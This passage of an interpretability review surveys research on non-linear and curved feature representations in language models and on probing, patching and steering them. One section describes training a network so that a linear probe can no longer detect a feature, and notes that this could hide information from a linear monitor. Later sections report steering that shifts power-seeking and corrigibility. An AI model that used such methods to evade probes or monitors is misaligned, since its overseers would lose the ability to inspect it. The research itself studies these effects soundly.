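where e_B is the direction of token B, and so on. After outputting B, the network receives it back as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves D as the largest.

A linear probe can't tell whether the second token is D. In a two-token list where the token directions are perpendicular, the reading along e_D is 0 if neither token is D, 0.1 if only the second is, 1 if only the first is, and 1.1 if both are. The correct answers for these readings are no, yes, no and yes, so no threshold works. Steering has a related problem, because the strength of the vector determines which position changes. Adding 0.1(e_C − e_D) changes a D in second place to C, and adding a tenth of that does the same in third place.

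Csordás and colleagues tested three formats by editing the state and checking whether the network then repeated the correctly altered list. They tried replacing a linear subspace for each position, replacing one for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and adding a token difference scaled to the position. These are the success rates:

| Dimensions | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token difference |
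|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At 64 dimensions, the success rate fell to 21% when the team fixed the terms that adjust the scale to the position. A probe that removed one layer at a time decoded the lists almost perfectly. This is strong evidence for the onion format in the smallest networks. But the scaled edits also worked in the largest networks, which had a linear subspace for each position. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the format that the edit assumes.

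### A feature hidden from linear probes

BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, ran a competition called *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* using a network with one feature that the organisers knew was non-linear. They had trained the network to recognise eight properties of short texts, such as whether a text mentions food. At one layer, the network represented seven of them linearly, and entrants had to find and explain the eighth.

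The network passes the output of an existing sentence encoder through five more layers, and the layer in question has 64 dimensions. One entrant trained a linear probe and a small non-linear network for each feature, with these AUROC scores:

| Feature | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Question | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colour | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Food | 0.996 | 0.995 |
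| Sentiment | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Country | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| Person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Body part | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The linear probe for "country" does no better than guessing, even though the network itself identifies country mentions with about 96% accuracy. The network encodes country mentions along the food direction. A positive reading there means that the text mentions food, and a negative one means that it doesn't. A reading close to zero, on either side, means that the text mentions a country. The square of the food reading alone predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The two properties are independent in the data, so this result isn't due to countries and food tending to appear together.

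Other entrants found that a plane shows more of the structure, with country texts near the centre and the rest further out. One tested whether the network uses distance from the centre. Moving texts without a country towards the centre made the network answer "country" in 82% of cases, and moving country texts outwards reversed the answer in 99%. The other seven answers hardly changed. A fixed steering vector can't do this, because the direction towards the centre differs between texts.

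Probing the neighbouring layers would have revealed the feature. Linear probes for "country" had 99% accuracy one layer earlier and 96% one layer later, compared with 43% at the chosen layer. The chosen layer's ReLU removed a linear copy by setting negative neuron values to zero, and the next layer rebuilt one from the distance. This sudden gap suggests that the organisers trained the network specifically to hide the feature there.

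An entrant then produced the same effect deliberately by training a network against a linear probe for "country". The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.519, while a non-linear probe still reached 0.974 and the network identified every feature with at least 94.9% accuracy. Developers who train a model to lower a linear monitor's score could in principle leave the information in the model where the monitor can't detect it.

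### Would large models do the same?

Elhage and colleagues expected non-linear storage to be uncommon. A model would have to unpack the information before its mostly linear operations could use it, and gradient descent, the usual training method, might not easily find matching ways to pack and unpack it. They worked through a scheme that stores two numbers in one, roughly by using the leading digit for one number and the remaining digits for the other. They estimated that it would need about 36 neurons before it saved space compared with linear storage.

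In the onion networks, gradient descent produced a non-linear format that nobody had built in. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models might face similar pressure, since they too have far more features than dimensions. But an onion representation only suits a list that the network reads back in order or in reverse, and a language model often needs one fact without first decoding several others. The larger recurrent networks also learned the task without an onion representation. Onion representations therefore seem unlikely to be a general format for language models, though they could still occur in narrow tasks.

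## Measuring the shape of features in trained language models

Researchers have to infer the shape of a feature in a trained language model from the model's activations. They have found circles and twisting curves in several models. It is harder to say what these shapes imply about a model, because simple word counts from ordinary text can produce many of them.

### A definition that a computer can check

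Engels and colleagues wanted to find multi-dimensional features without choosing the concepts in advance. To test whether a feature is irreducible, they treat it as a cloud of points f, with one point for each input on which the feature is active. The feature fails if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The cloud is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b.
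- The cloud is a mixture of two groups of points that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of the groups.

A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, for example, is always separable, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent.

Real activations are too noisy to meet either condition exactly, so the team measures how close a cloud comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. For a two-dimensional cloud, the team tries 1,000 angles and estimates I at each one by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. The index is low if some angle makes the two coordinates nearly independent. For a ring it stays high, because at every angle one coordinate narrows the other down to two possible values.

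The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]),

where the maximum is over all directions v and constants c. This is the largest share of the points that fits inside one thin, straight band. The number ε, which the team set to 0.1, fixes the band's width relative to the typical size of v·f + c. Two features that are each active half the time but never together would score at least 50%, because one band can hold all the points of either feature. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle would score only 29%, because no such band holds more than two of them. A good candidate for an irreducible feature therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

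### Searching an SAE's dictionary

The search relies on an SAE representing a circle with many dictionary entries spread around it, only a few of which are active at a time. Two entries could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighbouring entries have similar directions, so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should collect the entries for one circle. This grouping worked on artificial data with two circles in separate planes.

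Engels and colleagues rebuilt a real model's activations using one group of entries at a time. On each reconstruction, they ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which points vary most, and averaged the two indices over several planes formed by the leading components.

They first applied the method to GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model, and divided about 25,000 SAE entries from one layer into 1,000 clusters. They looked through roughly 500 of the clusters by hand and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

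The team ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The days of the week came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Combining the two scores another way put them 8th, 105th and 12th. The researchers had already picked out the three circles by eye, so these high ranks mainly show that the indices agree with human judgement. The team wasn't sure whether it had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters.

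In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the search produced about 2,700 clusters. The team inspected around 2,000 of them and found the days and months again, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. On the circle of months, tokens for "winter" fell between December and January, and in another test "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday. Olah had suggested looking for this kind of continuity, though a blend of separate Monday and Tuesday directions would also land between the two days.

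Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few multi-dimensional features. They may not have recognised some, the clustering may have been too weak, most such features may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

### Counting characters along a curve

A more detailed case involves a model that has to track a number. Many documents, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters already in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. But its input consists of tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks.

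A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985, but the model's representation of the count was not confined to one direction. The team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six components held 95% of the variance between the averages, and the 150 points formed a curve that twisted through those six dimensions, roughly like a helix in the first three.

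By bending through a few extra dimensions, the curve keeps nearby counts distinguishable without making any vector very long. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the largest would need very long vectors. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard size, after which only the angle between two points matters. A straight line covers at most 180 degrees, or about 1.2 degrees per count. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid these problems but use up 150 dimensions.

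Packing the curve into six dimensions causes what the team calls ringing. Ideally, each count would resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others. In six dimensions, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart, then becomes positive again. The team found the same pattern when it trained a separate probe for each count. A probe's score was highest around its own count, fell on either side, and rose slightly again further away. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that the line is closer to that count.

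The extra dimensions also let the model compare two numbers. The model stores the line width on a similar curve, and an attention head rotates one curve against the other so that a count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. This produces a strong match when the line is nearly full. If each number were stored in one dimension, a linear map couldn't rotate it. The head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep growing without marking where the line ends. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain. Later in the model, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. A boundary derived from averages predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

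So the number is easy to read linearly near the start of the computation, the yes-or-no decision is nearly linear at the end, and much of the computation in between consists of rotating curves. Gurnee and colleagues began by training one-dimensional probes and made little progress. They didn't know, for instance, to look for the line width separately from the character count. They learned what to look for from the dictionary entries of a relative of the SAE. Ten entries covered the whole range of counts, each active over part of it. In one example, an entry for roughly 35–55 characters and another for 45–65 were active on the same word.

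### How SAEs split a curve

Those ten entries are accurate, but none of them represents "the character count". Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem more generally and distinguished three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of entries spans the curve's subspace. The same entries are active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths give the position.
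- In shattering, each entry responds to one stretch of the curve, and few entries are active together.
- In dilution, many partly redundant entries overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

The team trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the SAEs on prompts that varied a single concept, such as a person's age or the temperature, and measured how much of each concept's shape a limited number of SAE entries could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving as the number of entries rose well past the number of dimensions the shape occupied, which is a sign of dilution. The designs enforce sparsity in different ways, so the dilution doesn't appear to be specific to one of them.

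A single entry can be misleading, as the entries for years show. Some followed the last digit and became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who named an entry from its most active examples might call it "years ending in 7", which would describe the entry fairly but miss that the model places all the years on one curve. Similarly, if a model represents degrees of certainty on a curve, a monitor that tracks one entry may respond to mild doubt and miss strong doubt.

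Splitting may also explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often have different entries, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that the entries matched poorly when they compared SAEs across random text, but that the SAEs agreed closely when they compared only the activations along a particular curve.

Their results also cast doubt on the search that found the weekday circle. Entries that capture a curve together can be nearly perpendicular, and entries for distant parts of it needn't point in similar directions. In a small test with three entries each for colours, days and temperatures, cosine similarity failed to group the entries correctly. It worked better to look at which entries were active together. One method fits the model

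p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ),

where sᵢ is +1 if entry i is active and −1 if it isn't. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each entry is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining link between two entries. A strongly negative link is informative too, because entries for different stretches of one curve tend to exclude each other. The method recovered known shapes and turned up a new one, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But the team calls this sort of recovery unreliable, since many entries respond to a mixture of things.

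### Circles from word counts

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle of months from how often pairs of words appear near each other. This is a simpler explanation than the obvious one, that the model has learned how the calendar works.

They started with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from these pair counts. The relevant table is approximately

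Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear close together and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i. Earlier work had shown that the leading components of the trained vectors are the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February then have the same value as November and December. Moving every month forward by one place leaves the table unchanged, and the eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. Month t therefore has the coordinates

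√λ₁·cos(2πt/12), √λ₁·sin(2πt/12), √λ₂·cos(4πt/12), √λ₂·sin(4πt/12), …

up to a constant factor. The first two coordinates trace a circle. The next two go round twice as fast and, because their eigenvalue is smaller, add a ripple. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples.

The assumption fits real text fairly well. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that, in a sample of Wikipedia, calendar distance explained 87% of the variation in the table's entries for the months. The predicted shapes also match those that Karkada and colleagues measured in word embeddings, text-embedding models and large language models.

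Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from the Wikipedia co-occurrence table, and the resulting vectors still put the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so the months' positions can be recovered from how often each month appears with other words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, while number words didn't work.

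The theory also explains how a linear probe can succeed on a curve. A weighted sum of sines and cosines of different frequencies can closely approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover the year from a rippled curve. Each extra component improves the approximation. The character-counting probe probably succeeded for a similar reason, though the theory is about words and doesn't directly cover character counts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several attention heads build the character-count curve by adding their outputs together.

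Prieto and colleagues applied PCA directly to their table of which months appeared in which Wikipedia passages, without training a network, and the months formed a circle. In their small networks, the circle disappeared once there was enough room to give the months nearly perpendicular directions, although Roman numerals still had an ordered structure at that size. Whether such a shape appears can therefore depend on how much room a network has, and not only on the concept.

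The proofs cover word embeddings, so they don't show that large language models, which also use context, get their circles from pair counts alone. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, Karkada and colleagues found that the months became more circular from layer to layer, which a fixed table of word pairs can't explain. But the results do rule out the common argument that a neat circle is, by itself, evidence that a model has worked out a concept or computes with it.

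### How much a plot can show

Separate features can look like a circle in a plot, as the months did in the small networks, even if they overlap only slightly. If a model gives each day of the week its own direction, with a dot product of 0.1 between neighbouring days and 0 between all other pairs, the first two principal components place the seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon, in calendar order, because neighbouring days are slightly more alike. Those two components hold only 39% of the variance.

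Computing the mixture index in the same plane doesn't help, because it comes out at 29%, exactly as for a true circle. In all seven dimensions, one band can hold every day except Monday, so the index is at least 86%, which correctly indicates a mixture. Engels and colleagues averaged their indices over planes because the full calculation takes too much computation, so their scores alone can't rule out this explanation.

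It therefore matters how much of the variance a plot leaves out. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues found that six components hold 95% of the variance. If the 150 counts had equally long, perpendicular directions, any six components would hold only about 4%.

The shape researchers report can also depend on how many components they examine. Earlier work had reported that several language models represent stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found further structure in five of seven models. The components came in blocks of three, five and seven dimensions, as spherical harmonics do. These are the equivalent, on a sphere, of sines and cosines on a circle. The first block alone looks like an ordinary sphere, so an analysis that stops at three components will show only a sphere. The team also recovered a rough version of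 the sky from word counts in four old astronomy books.

A model may not use a shape even if the shape has been measured correctly. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar problems about months, about as many as guessing would. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better, but observing their circles couldn't show whether the models used them, so Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles to test this.

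### How common are multi-dimensional features?

Nobody knows what share of a language model's features are multi-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues call curved shapes ubiquitous, but they mostly studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, which are the most likely to have such shapes. Their prompts also changed little besides the concept, as in "They are 40 years old", so that concept was bound to dominate the plot. Their results are good evidence that curves occur for many quantities, but little evidence about features such as whether a text is in French. Engels and colleagues searched more broadly and found only a few clear cases, but their grouping method may miss most multi-dimensional features.

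Some evidence also supports one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that SAEs of different sizes share many features, and that some broad features split into narrower ones in medium-sized SAEs and then reappeared in larger ones. For example, entries for a country's regions might replace the entry for the whole country in a medium-sized SAE, and a larger SAE might contain both. A family of related entries can therefore reflect a hierarchy of one-dimensional features rather than a curve. These tests used text-embedding models, so the pattern may not carry over to models that generate text.

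The paper also proves that, under the linear representation hypothesis, there is only one efficient set of one-dimensional features. But the proof requires every small combination of features to occur in some input. Entries on opposite sides of a circle are rarely active together, so the theorem doesn't determine how to describe the weekdays.

Researchers would also have to agree on what to count. Gurnee and colleagues treat it as equally valid to describe the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku as one feature on a curve or as ten entries in a dictionary. They prefer the curve because it makes the computation much simpler to explain, but they could find it only because they already knew which number to vary. Nobody knows what the equivalent number would be for a concept like deception.

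## Intervention experiments: do models use the shapes that are measured?

To test whether a model uses a shape in its activations, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the shape. They have studied the weekday circle most closely. The results are good evidence that some models read the day from it. There is much less evidence that positions between two days have a meaning, or that models add days by moving around the circle.

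### Activation patching

Most of these experiments build on activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, as in causal abstraction. For example, researchers might store the activation at a chosen layer and token for "Two days from Friday is" and put it in the same place in a run on "Two days from Monday is". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, that activation contained the information about which day the prompt named.

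Replacing a whole activation shows where the information is, but not what form it has. Researchers can test the form by replacing only the part along one direction v, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Here h_A comes from the first prompt and h_B from the second. The patched activation's component along v matches the first prompt, and the rest stays as it was in the second. The method also works for planes and larger subspaces. The illusion seen earlier with gender and verb number can occur there too, with a patch changing the output through a subspace that the model doesn't normally use.

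### Overwriting the day

Engels and colleagues tested the circle on 49 weekday problems and 144 month problems. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. Neither model could do the same sums when they were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

To find the circle, the team took the activations at the day's token, kept their five leading principal components, and fitted a linear map M that sends day number a as close as possible to

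circle(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)).

They then replaced the activation with

h* = h̄ + M⁺(circle(a′) − Mh̄),

where h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, a′ is the new day, and M⁺ converts a position in the plane back into an activation. The result combines the new day's position on the circle with an average of everything else. The averaging matters because another copy of the original day elsewhere in the activation could otherwise counteract the change.

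In the early layers of both models, overwriting the circle shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Overwriting the circle usually worked better than copying all five components from another prompt and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

The plane the team found by grouping SAE entries also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it was slightly less effective than the fitted plane. But when the team applied both planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had almost no effect, while the SAE plane worked about as well as at layer 8. The result therefore doesn't depend on fitting a circle to these particular prompts.

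This is strong evidence that the model can get the day named in the prompt from just two dimensions. It is weaker evidence for a continuous circle, because the patch only moved activations to seven known positions and would work equally well if later layers treated those positions as seven separate labels. Engels and colleagues also tried positions all over the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and found that the angle determined the answer. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position, so their map can't show whether the model's output changes gradually or suddenly between days.

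### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked at the whole output instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B similar questions and averaged its activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. Through the seven averages they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. If s(u) is the point at position u on this curve, there are two ways to move from one day's average h₀ to another's, h₁:

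- linear steering: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
- manifold steering: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days on the curve. Linear steering adds t times the mean difference h₁ − h₀. Both paths end at the same activation, so the methods differ only at intermediate strengths.

Before steering anything, the team compared distances between activations with distances between outputs. They described each output by the probabilities of the seven days plus one for all other tokens, and fitted a second curve through the outputs. These are the correlations with distance along the output curve:

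| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The large gap for ages is only weak evidence that one shape produces the other, because any two curves that pass through the ages in the same order and at a steady pace will have nearly proportional distances.

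The steering results are better evidence. Steering along the spline moved probability from each day to its neighbour, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of the line, some unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the concept's values. Averaged over the four concepts, linear steering took the outputs 2.8 times as far from the natural output curve as manifold steering did.

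Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve, without requiring the activations to lie on the spline. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the spline with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the scores were only 0.47 and 0.24, so the two curves match much less closely than the correlations suggest.

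In all four tasks, the model's next token was a value of the steered concept, and the team steered close to the output. They list refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the concepts that still need testing.

### Seven days or a continuous ring?

A spline through seven points gets its shape between them from the fitting method, not from data. In *manifold steering*, an online explainer from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, the outputs form seven clusters in a rough circle, and a curve is fitted to them. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the stretches between the clusters mean anything.

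They used the same kind of spline but steered much earlier, at layer 2, on the day's token in sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." They measured the response at the end of the sentence. Equal steps around the ring had unequal effects. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days, and this contrast grew from layer to layer.

The team also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one, its overall size is

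‖J‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ²).

Around the ring, this number had seven minima, one at each day. The low values extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie on activation plateaus, which are regions with sharp boundaries where small changes have little effect on later layers. The minima therefore suggest that the seven days are natural states of the model and that the points between them are not.

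The strength of this evidence depends on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were at points between days than at the days themselves.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The pattern is clear along the ring in the two larger models, but it is small overall and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations. The evidence for seven separate states therefore comes more from their search for text that would put an activation between two days.

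Engels and colleagues had found that the model's representation of "very late on Monday" moves towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but they were small. Stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane.

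The team then steered the model's representation of the day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size outside the ring, along the direction that separates late prompts from early ones, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

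Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near the spoke of one day or the other and moved inwards as the odds became more even. At even odds, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. The two groups were easy to separate when the days were two or three apart, but they overlapped when the days were adjacent, which is where a continuous ring would be most plausible.

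In ordinary web text, the typical scatter of activations around each day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. This suggests that the preceding text mostly shifts all seven days together rather than moving Monday towards Tuesday. Without this correction, however, activations do fall in the gaps between days.

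### Why steering at layer 28 looks smoother

The two teams steered at different layers. By layer 28 of 32, the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so a small change there passes almost directly into the scores for the next token. Probabilities vary smoothly with those scores, so steering from one day to another shifts probability gradually between them. After a change at layer 2, many more layers can reduce a small shift or amplify a larger one until the answer changes to the next day.

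The prompts don't explain the difference. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, steering the day's token at layer 2 again gave steps, and steering the answer position at layer 28 gave a smooth change. This comparison changed both the layer and the token, which is hard to avoid because the answer position doesn't yet contain the day at layer 2. Steering the answer position had no success until about layer 18.

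The two sets of results are compatible. Near the output, a straight path between two days gives mixtures that the model wouldn't normally produce, and following the curve avoids them. That makes manifold steering useful for control, but doesn't show that the model stores anything between Monday and Tuesday. The spokes result is good evidence against a continuous weekday variable, but it may not extend to quantities that vary continuously, since weekdays have only seven values. Gupta and colleagues left concepts such as colour for later work.

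Plateaus also appear with ordinary text, not just weekdays. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, traced paths between pairs of activations from such text and passed points along each path through several layers. The output changed slowly near each activation and quickly in between, as if a barrier separated the two. Pairs of artificial activations with matching statistics mostly lacked this barrier, and barrier height alone distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.938 in all the models tested. The team concluded that natural activations lie in separate basins and that later layers pull slightly displaced activations back.

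If that is right, a steering vector's effect won't grow in proportion to its strength. A weak push may do almost nothing, while a slightly stronger one may move the activation into another basin and change the behaviour abruptly. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing and another for complying. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. They also chose the strength separately for each input so that the activation just reached the target basin. When they steered from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did, but only 4% more Chinese ones.

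### Steering a continuous quantity

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous quantity. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The team calls this inferred distribution the model's belief. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation instead gave another curve.

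They then tried to move a prediction centred on 300 to one centred on 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The centre moved as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out. Following a spline through the average activations mostly kept the original spread. For comparison, an equal mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224 instead of 100.

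Wide predictions also occur without steering. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from around 300 to around 700, the model's predictions widened for a while before settling. The problem is that the steering vector widened the predictions when the researchers wanted only to shift their average. A developer who steered a model's estimate this way and checked only the average would not notice that the predictions had also become less certain.

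Linear probes read the mean from the same activations with accuracy ranging from 87% in the earliest layer to 99% in the last. Yet steering along the difference between two of these probes also widened the predictions. Combining probes for the intermediate values worked better, but only for means between 300 and 500. All these experiments used lists of numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues note that such continuous scales are harder to find in ordinary language.

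To test how much curvature matters in general, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, varied it directly in artificial data. They placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, so that a larger κ meant a more tightly curved surface, and mapped the points into 512 dimensions. They compared steering with a mean difference to their own method, which transforms the activations using quadratic or cubic functions, moves them in a straight line in the transformed space, and approximately reverses the transformation, so that the path in the original space is a curve.

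Below κ = 2, linear and curved steering performed about equally. Above roughly 8, linear steering pushed points far off the surface, and above 10, curved steering pushed them only about a third as far. This fits the idea that linear steering works on nearly flat regions and fails on sharply curved ones. But the sphere shrinks as κ grows, while the range of steering strengths (α) stayed the same. Part of the failure may come from steps too large for the sphere, which a smaller α could fix.

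On two real models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the results were mixed. Across eight behaviours in each model, the curved method had the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons, the smaller in five, and tied in one. In the Llama model, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, against 16 for linear steering, but was far worse at making responses rude. Its biggest advantage was on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which it shifted by 93 points in Phi-3.5-mini, against 2 for linear steering. However, linear steering barely moved any of the four multiple-choice behaviours in that model, so the baseline may have been weak. The artificial data show that curvature can matter, but the model results don't establish that it is the usual reason steering fails.

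### Adding months without the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It doesn't turn a circle of months halfway round, which a model that stores the months in a circle could do. Small networks trained on modular addition do use something like this rotation.

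They first located where the model does the addition. At the last token of the question, they could change the starting month or the number of months by patching a small subspace just before layer 18's MLP. After that MLP, patching the inputs mostly stopped working and patching the answer began to work. A circle for the starting month appeared at that month's token throughout the model. But at the last token, where the addition happens, the team couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

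That alone wouldn't be conclusive, because the team's probe might have missed a circle. The stronger test was to patch activations between different kinds of problem. When the team copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. If answers like 114 are counted, the patch produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases.

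The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both correspond to September. They would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the intermediate result can't be just a position on that circle. When the model answered a month question wrongly, patching often showed that it had still computed the right sum. For "twenty months after October", for instance, it had computed 30 but failed to convert it to June.

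The model uses circular features in the addition, but not the circle of months. These features represent the sum and repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits counting in tens. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, do most of the computation for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it to 86%.

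This is compatible with the earlier patching results, because a model can read its input from a circle without doing the calculation on it. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token that names the day, and so changed which day the model started from. Feucht and colleagues examined what happens after the model copies that information to the last token. However, the two teams used different models, and Feucht and colleagues tested only forward addition. They also didn't work out how the model turns 14 back into February.

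### Activations that never occur naturally

Each of these experiments can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Suppose two components of an activation are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Changing only the first component from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0). If later layers use only the first component, the mismatch has no effect. If they respond to the mismatch itself, the output reflects how the model handles an impossible state rather than how it normally works.

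*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common intervention methods often move activations away from their natural distribution, which can be harmless or seriously misleading depending on how later layers respond. Circular patching can have this problem because it replaces everything outside the plane with an average that may match no real prompt. Feucht and colleagues had to scale their circular features to ten times their natural size to steer the sums reliably. Their experiments that patched values from one problem into another are more convincing because the model had computed those values itself.

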